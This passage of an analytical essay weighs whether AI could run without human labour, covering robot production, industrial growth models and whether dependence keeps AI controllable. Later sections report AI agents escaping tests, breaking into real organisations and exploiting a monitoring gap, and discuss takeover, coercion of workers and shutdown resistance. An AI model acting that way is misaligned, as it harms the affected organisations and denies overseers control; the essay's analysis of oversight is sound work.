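Binder's figures give a rough estimate of H. He calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. If all of that price ultimately paid for labour at the same rate, H would be about 1,000 hours. A robot that was scrapped after a week would have worked for at most 168 hours. But a robot that broke down every week and took another robot five hours to fix would still do far more work than its repairs required. Lee's objection is therefore most serious for faults that only a factory can fix, or that need a scarce part.

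Robot makers publish little about durability. IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* reports that an 11-month trial of Figure's humanoids at a BMW plant totaled 1,250 robot hours. That is slightly more than the 1,000 hours in the estimate, but the robots may have been able to run much longer. We also can't tell from the total how often people had to repair them.

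#### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of workers know details such as which settings prevent a problem on one particular machine.

Cotra's first reply is that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. That depends on people recording what they know while they still do the job. Her second is that more capable AI will be better at working things out from textbooks and experiments, but experiments take time. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand processing steps over about three months, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips would get only about four rounds of trial and error a year. It could test single steps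 much faster and run many tests at once, but some faults show up only at the end.

TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that this know-how can be moved, but with difficulty. The company postponed its first plant there from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers with specialised skills, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The plant now makes advanced chips, but it relied on people like these technicians, who are missing from Lee's thought experiment.

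#### Who would pay to automate the last 1%?

Clara Collier, who interviewed them, thought it would be hugely profitable to run TSMC's plants without people. Lee was less sure, because a plant without workers would save on wages but might not make chips much faster. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, so there will be strong pressure to build new plants, and that the supply of skilled staff is one limit on expansion.

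Lee's example of slow progress is Starship, which makes pavement delivery robots. When he saw the robots six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and thin profit margins.

He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables or crawling through tight spaces to connect them. These tasks are scattered around the world. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machines get stuck.

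Binder thinks such tasks would hardly matter for growth. If people must still do a share s of all tasks, the workers freed from everything else can move to those tasks, and output can grow by a factor of

1 / s

before workers run short. If s is one in twenty, output can grow twentyfold, and if it is 1%, a hundredfold. That works as long as there are people to move. Without any people, nobody does the last 1%, and production eventually stops if even one of those tasks is essential. The same 1% that barely slows an automated economy would therefore prevent AI from being self-sufficient.

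Companies may also have the least financial incentive to automate these tasks. A company that sends a technician up a mast twice a year saves almost nothing by designing a robot to do it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, as general language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. A company that already owned such robots could use them on the mast without designing a new one. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots becoming general, because specialised automation could keep expanding for decades without replacing the last workers.

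### How many people does AI need?

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees, though neither has counted them. Cotra would like someone to map everything involved in making and running AI, work out how many people could disappear without affecting it, and track how that number changes.

She also suggests weaker milestones than full self-sufficiency. In one, a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks a society run this way, with AI supplying the expertise and people doing the physical work, could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, if people were willing to work that way. But he thinks it would take far more than a thousand workers, probably tens of millions, because the jobs are so spread out.

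### The factory that could make 96% of itself

Closure is the share of an industrial system's parts, materials, energy and information that the system can produce itself. In 1980 a NASA summer study used the idea to design a factory for the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land, set up solar panels, dig and refine lunar soil, make parts from it, and assemble a second factory in about a year. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, treats matter, energy and information as separate requirements. For matter, designers must check whether the factory can make every kind of part it contains, and whether it can make enough of each quickly enough.

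The report cites earlier research on manufacturing in space, which had put achievable closure at 90% to 96%. Engineers called the missing 4% to 10% "vitamin parts" because a factory would need only small amounts of them but couldn't do without them. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The earlier studies were about factories that made other products, so they are weak evidence about one that copies itself, and nobody has built the lunar factory.

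At 96% closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imports, so a 40-tonne stockpile would be enough for ten copies. Raising closure to 98% would double the number of copies, but the factory would still depend on imports.

The last few per cent are hard because each new machine adds its own parts to the list of things the factory must make. A machine that grinds ball bearings, for example, needs bearings, motors, a controller and very hard grinding wheels. Chips are the extreme case, because the most advanced lithography machines have more than 100,000 parts, come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and depend on thousands of suppliers. A later plan for lunar industry, which Clark summarises, also leaves electronics until last. Its first generation of machines makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, and only the sixth makes all its electronics on the Moon.

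Industry on Earth, taken as a whole, already makes all its own parts, but it can't make its workers. For AI, closure (the ability of a system to produce everything it needs) is therefore mostly a matter of replacing human labour and know-how. The tasks that still need humans are the "vitamins", the inputs the system can't supply itself. A smaller AI civilisation would lose part of the advantage of already having all the parts, because it would have to reproduce the whole chain of suppliers at a smaller scale.

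### From 10,000 robots a year to 100 million

If factories make 10,000 humanoids a year and output doubles every year, output after t years is

10,000 × 2^t

It reaches 100 million a year when 2^t = 10,000, which takes about 13.3 years. This roughly fits Lee's estimate that it will take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. But he disputes that today's humanoids are good enough to be that prototype.

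Production has recently grown faster than this, though nobody agrees on the numbers. For 2025, Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000 shipped, and Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* reports 16,000 installed. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026, and Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, gives a fourth:

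| Period | Humanoid robots | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 13,000 shipped | Omdia |
| 2025 | 16,000 installed | Counterpoint |
| First half of 2026 | 19,100 shipped | Smart Analytics Global |
| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 shipped | Counterpoint |
| First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 shipped by Chinese makers alone | A Chinese industry alliance |
| First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 shipped by China alone | The head of a Chinese industry body |
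| First nine months of 2026 | Over 38,000 shipped | Counterpoint |

Even the lowest counts imply that output will have at least tripled in 2026. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoid robots that year and 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng toàn cầu*. If annual output doubled every year from 60,000, it would reach 100 million in about 2037. The company's forecast implies a doubling every 16 months, and at that pace output would reach 100 million in about 2040.

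Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That rise has begun, but most of the new robots are not doing industrial work. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) attributes most of the recent growth to theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factory and warehouse projects are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Lee also said he would watch cost and ease of repair. Binder notes that Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so prices are falling to the level Lee would need to see, but the shipment figures don't cover repairs.

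### Could automated industry double every year?

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described an "industrial explosion" that might follow if robots and factories could build more of themselves. They expect it to start with people working under AI direction. Fully automated factories would come next and could double about once a year with existing technology. Much later, microscopic machines might double in days or weeks.

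Binder reaches a similar figure for the automated factories from US government data on what about 400 industries buy from one another. The method, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, finds the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. For an imaginary economy that makes a single product, the rate is

g = (1 − a) / k − d

Here a is the share of output that production uses up, k is the value of machinery and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output, and d is the share of that machinery and buildings that wears out each year. If a is 0.5, k is 0.8 and d is 0.06, then g is about 0.56 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / g, or about 15 months. Binder's full calculation, in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, also gives 0.56 if factories keep their present hours, and 0.79 if they run around the clock, which would double output in under 11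 months.

Today's economy grows much more slowly partly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces. More factories would also be of little use without more workers to staff them. If factories could make the workers, the labor limit would disappear.

The first doubling would take longer than the next because the United States makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that output of machinery and metals could double within months, but that energy production would take roughly four to five years to double once the model includes construction delays and some consumption. The next doubling would take a little over two years. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year, assuming robots cost $30,000 each and factories run day and night.

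#### What the calculation assumes

Binder assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work involved. His result therefore concerns how fast self-sufficient industry could grow and cannot settle whether Cotra or Lee is right about when it will be possible. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also find that growth would rise dramatically under the same assumption.

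The result is more sensitive to costs than Binder's essay suggests. The essay says that robots and chips ten times as expensive would make no significant difference, but in *part 1* that change lengthens the doubling time at present working hours from about 15 months to just over two years. That is a significant slowdown, though growth would still be extraordinarily fast.

The economists Jones and Tonetti find much slower growth because they don't assume that machines do everything. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones people still do limit output even when machines do most of the rest. Accelerating automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. They call their numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation. But the same mechanism is behind Lee's last 1%, and it is a good reason not to treat almost complete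 automation as nearly equivalent to complete automation.

Readers of *part 1* argued that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, because they are complicated to make and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital his economy needs, though he had not investigated the problem in detail and accepted that it might be hidden within a larger industry in the data. The objection seems reasonable to me in one respect, because a cheap part can still stop production if nobody can make more of it, and prices don't capture that.

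Another reader asked who would buy all this output. People want only so many cars, but governments could spend almost without limit in an arms race, and AI systems that controlled the factories would not need customers. Demand might therefore restrain growth while people remained in charge, but it does not limit what the machines could build.

### Robots made from other robots' parts

Robots that repaired themselves would need fewer spare parts and repair shops. In *Robot Metabolism*, a Columbia University project, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) built robots that extend themselves with parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The basic part is the Truss Link, a motorised bar 28 centimetres long that can lengthen by about half and attaches to other links with magnets at both ends.

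Six links joined into two flat shapes, which combined and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. In another test, a robot dropped a link that had shut down and replaced it with one it had found. A finished robot also helped others form by lifting them from above.

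People supplied nearly everything else. They made the links, from parts that cost more than $200 each, and charged the batteries. They built a sloping course with a ledge and an obstacle in the right places for the folding step, and adjusted it over 37 attempts. An operator controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical test. Even after the researchers had settled on a set-up for the crane test, the test succeeded only three times in ten.

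Wyder and colleagues suggest that the links could grow on their own even if they moved at random. Their simulations give this little support, since no tetrahedron formed in 2,000 random runs. In terms of closure, the robots assembled themselves but produced none of their own parts or energy and little of the information that guided them. Replacing a whole link is still a sensible way to repair a robot because it avoids fiddly work inside a joint, but it leaves the hard part to the factory that makes the links.

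### Growing machines instead of building them

Living things already copy themselves without mines or chip plants. Lee thinks robots of steel and plastic may never match some abilities of the human body, such as healing a cut finger. Cotra instead concludes from this comparison that a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that led to small, partly biological machines. She thinks these could make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots did. She speculates that AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

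One proposal on the forum page for *The industrial explosion* starts with something like fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. Many of them would merge and change form, as a caterpillar does, into large "biorobots" that could build factories and mines. At one doubling every two days, a gram would become about a million tonnes in 80 days.

That calculation leaves out the several million tonnes of food that a million tonnes of insects would need, which other organisms would have to grow first. Biologists also understand far too little to design such creatures. Fruit flies have about 14,000 genes. In 2016 a team led by Craig Venter made a bacterium with only 473, close to the fewest it could live on, and did not know what 149 of them did.

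Scientists disagree about whether chemistry would allow machines to build things atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a robot's fingers would be too large to control individual atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of such machines, replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules precisely. Cells show that microscopic machinery can copy itself, but they work in water with a limited range of materials, and nobody has built a general-purpose version.

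*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why the idea of nanotech remains popular. Microscopic machines might spread quickly and secretly and could do without human industry, whereas people would notice an AI building millions of robots. But the essay notes that many people consider both nanotech and superintelligence unlikely, and the combination even less likely. It also says AI probably could not run on biological material. If so, biorobots could replace the robots in Cotra's list but would still have to build chip plants to make more of the AI that directed them.

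## Does dependence on people keep AI under human control?

By Cotra's guess, today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people. Anyone who finds this reassuring may have either of two claims in mind: that people can switch an AI off, or that an AI that needs people has a reason not to harm them. The switch-off claim rests on these premises:

1. An AI system stops without electricity and working chips.
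2. People supply both, so they can withhold them.
3. People would notice a dangerous system in time and choose to act.
4. So people can stop a dangerous AI.

This would work on any machine, even one with no goals, but only if people do something. The self-interest claim asks nothing of people and a good deal of the AI:

1. An AI system cannot run for long without people's work.
2. It has goals that it can achieve only by continuing to run.
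3. It understands this and plans ahead.
4. Harming people would end the work it needs.
5. So it has a reason not to harm them.

### Would an AI that killed everyone also end itself?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, so self-interest gives an AI a reason to spare people. If it killed everyone today, nobody would be left to run the grid, replace worn-out GPUs or pass on what chip engineers know, and the AI would stop too.

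A more capable AI could be confident of surviving only if it had first practised the work, such as making chips. AI Impacts thinks people could spot an AI doing this much more easily than one hiding its intentions. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still can't make a chip. The AI could try to enslave or persuade the workers it needed, but they live all over the world, and it would have to succeed with nearly all of them.

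AI Impacts admits that its argument assumes an AI with long-term goals. An AI without such goals would have less reason to preserve itself, but also less reason to seize resources or get rid of anyone.

The argument comes down to a comparison. Let h be the AI's chance of surviving if it leaves people alone, and s its chance if it kills them. Its own survival gives it a reason to spare people only while

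h > s

For a model that needs a whole data centre, s is close to zero now, because grid power and backup diesel would probably run out within a week. But h can fall as well. People might switch the AI off or, as *But why would the AI kill us?* points out, build a second superintelligence that threatens it. An AI that was almost sure people would shut it down might therefore accept poor odds on its own. It could also run on existing chips while it learned to make new ones, as Byrnes argues.

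#### Using human industry until something better exists

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect s to rise. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence could use human infrastructure until it had developed its own. For example, it could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology. It would start with the industrial civilisation that humans had to build from nothing. It would not have to wait for its population to grow, because software can be copied onto a million computers almost immediately.

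This reply assumes an AI far more capable than people, and a period in which people keep the power on because they either don't realise what the AI is building or can't stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the dependence will end, but they don't claim that an AI could safely kill everyone before then.

#### Ruling people instead of replacing them

Cotra agrees with AI Impacts about extinction. In Planned Obsolescence she writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either. But she finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks. Those AIs would need people alive and working but could still mistreat them, as a mine owner can mistreat the miners he needs.

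Cotra's reply doesn't depend on a breakthrough in robotics, but it assumes that the AI can keep enough people at work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. That would be extremely hard with tens of millions of workers. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said he hoped people would not put up with an AI directing them through earpieces. Cotra is more concerned about what happens as automation reduces the number of workers an AI needs. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a few willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough.

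Neither reply refutes the AI Impacts argument as it applies to present systems. Cotra's reply shows that the argument offers little reassurance, because an AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge.

#### An AI that doesn't think that far ahead

A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts essay (TAI means transformative AI), raised a different problem. An AI might be capable of great damage but too short-sighted to foresee how that damage would affect itself. It could seize a large share of the world's computers and power, then later find that it needs some maintenance and nobody is left to provide it. The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war.

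Current AI agents resemble this system more than the far-sighted planner in the self-interest claim. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, and Claude models broke into real organisations to finish a test. No current system is known to be capable of damage on anything like the scale the reader imagines. But if one were, the prospect of destroying itself in the process might not deter it.

### What does it take to switch an AI off?

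Anyone can open a circuit breaker, but people must first know which machines run the system, have authority over them, agree to act, and be able to withstand the consequences. The best evidence so far of how this works in practice is from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the pauses that followed. Anthropic paused some work after finding that its own models had broken into real systems, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers a second pause at OpenAI:

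| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside companies' hacking tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests |
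| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, and longer for some | The same |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access |

#### How late did they notice?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The company had monitoring at the time but had not applied it to every training run and test. Its later tests suggest that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack.

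Anthropic started looking for break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure. Until then it had generally reviewed a sample of test transcripts afterwards, and it took more than six months to find an incident from January. Anthropic also says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The UK government's AI Security Institute began an evaluation on 25 July and told OpenAI only on 3 August that models from two companies had gone beyond its limits.

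OpenAI reacted much faster in September. It dates that incident to 20 September, and an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun at about the same time. OpenAI had concluded after July that safeguards must work as fast as the agents do. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concerning signal, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

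These alerts help only if the monitoring captures what the agents do. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and some escaped, moved between machines and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and says it found no easy way for agents to escape while also hiding from its monitors. But the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found a weakness earlier in the year that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

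Finding the right machines would be even harder if a system had copied itself elsewhere. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, for example, and the company has no list of the computers that run them.

#### Who has the authority?

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to pause their own work. A government would need legal power to stop an unwilling company, and two bills in the US Congress would create that power.

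Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it, and could fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November.

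The bill's definitions may not cover the attack that prompted it. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, and the definitions exclude incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, while the attack lasted three days.

The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, who would leave the switch with companies rather than officials, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who calls a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. The incidents of 2026 support Gates, since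 late detection caused more trouble than any lack of a switch.

#### Would people agree, and could they afford it?

Agreeing to stop is hard when a rival might carry on. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported slower development. President Trump dismissed the idea, and WLRN reports that he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Congressman Brett Guthrie said in October that a global pause would be difficult to enforce and that China would not stop, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

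Guthrie and Lieu both reject a general slowdown but support a kill switch for a system that goes rogue. It therefore seems easier to get people to agree to stop one dangerous system than to slow the whole industry, but only once they accept that the system is dangerous. The danger can go unnoticed for months, as it did when Anthropic's models were breaking into real systems before anyone at the company knew.

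OpenAI says its new security requirements caused great cost and delays to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI could absorb these costs and delays, partly because work on its products continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) likewise noted that neither company was stopping. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can halt some of its own training for weeks, but weak evidence that anyone could switch off a system on which millions of customers rely.

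### When people need the AI

Switching a system off becomes more expensive as people build their work around it. Let p be the probability that the system is about to cause serious harm, L the loss that switching it off would prevent, and C the cost of switching it off. Switching it off is worth the cost if

p > C / L

If halting a training run costs $10 million and could prevent $1 billion of damage, halting it is worthwhile when the chance of that damage exceeds 1%. If the system also handles hospital records and bank payments, and switching it off would cost $500 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. People would probably leave the system running while they waited for more evidence.

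An outage in July 2024 gives some idea of the harm, although the fault was in ordinary software. A defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some American emergency call centres lost service. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days because staff had to fix many computers by hand.

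The organisations recovered because they wanted the same software back, but if they deliberately switched off a dangerous AI, they would have to manage without it. That is still fairly easy for a hospital that uses AI to draft notes, because doctors can write their own. It would be much harder if the hospital had used AI to schedule operations and order medicines for ten years and no staff remembered how to do those jobs themselves.

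Cotra expects this kind of reliance to go much further. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she imagines a stage at which AI and robots run the whole AI supply chain better without people. By then, she writes, every country would depend wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Governments could keep people in essential military jobs, but a government that did so while its rivals automated might fear losing a war.

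The blogger Zvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that institutions also have to keep people around while they depend on human work. If AI does that work instead, people lose some of their influence over governments and employers as well as over AI. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

### Would an AI protect its power supply?

A machine can have a reason to keep its power on even without a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to resist unless its designers take precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that systems with very different goals may pursue some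 of the same things, including survival and resources, because these are useful for achieving almost any goal.

An AI has more reason to protect its power supply when its job takes longer. Suppose people have a 1% chance of switching it off on any given day. If its job takes 100 days, it has only a 37% chance of finishing (0.99¹⁰⁰), so it could gain a great deal by protecting the supply. If the job takes ten minutes, the chance of being switched off is less than one in ten thousand, and protecting the supply would hardly be worth the trouble. Even on the 100-day job, the AI would do better to leave the supply alone if interfering had more than a 63% chance of getting it shut down at once.

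"Almost any goal" also allows exceptions. A system whose goal includes stopping on request has no reason to prevent people from stopping it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a system that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence that its plan was bad.

The main objection is that an AI, like a person, can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Omohundro and Bostrom describe systems that consistently choose whatever best serves a goal. A language model trained to predict text and follow instructions may have no lasting goal, may not connect its task with its electricity supply, or may have learned to accept shutdown. In staged tests, some models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, which shows that this can happen but not how often it would in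 ordinary use. Anthropic attributes its models' break-ins partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and has not suggested that they were trying to stay switched on.

The self-interest claim applies only to an AI that cares about staying in operation and plans ahead, but such an AI would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It could keep the power-station workers at their jobs while making sure that nobody was willing or able to cut its supply.
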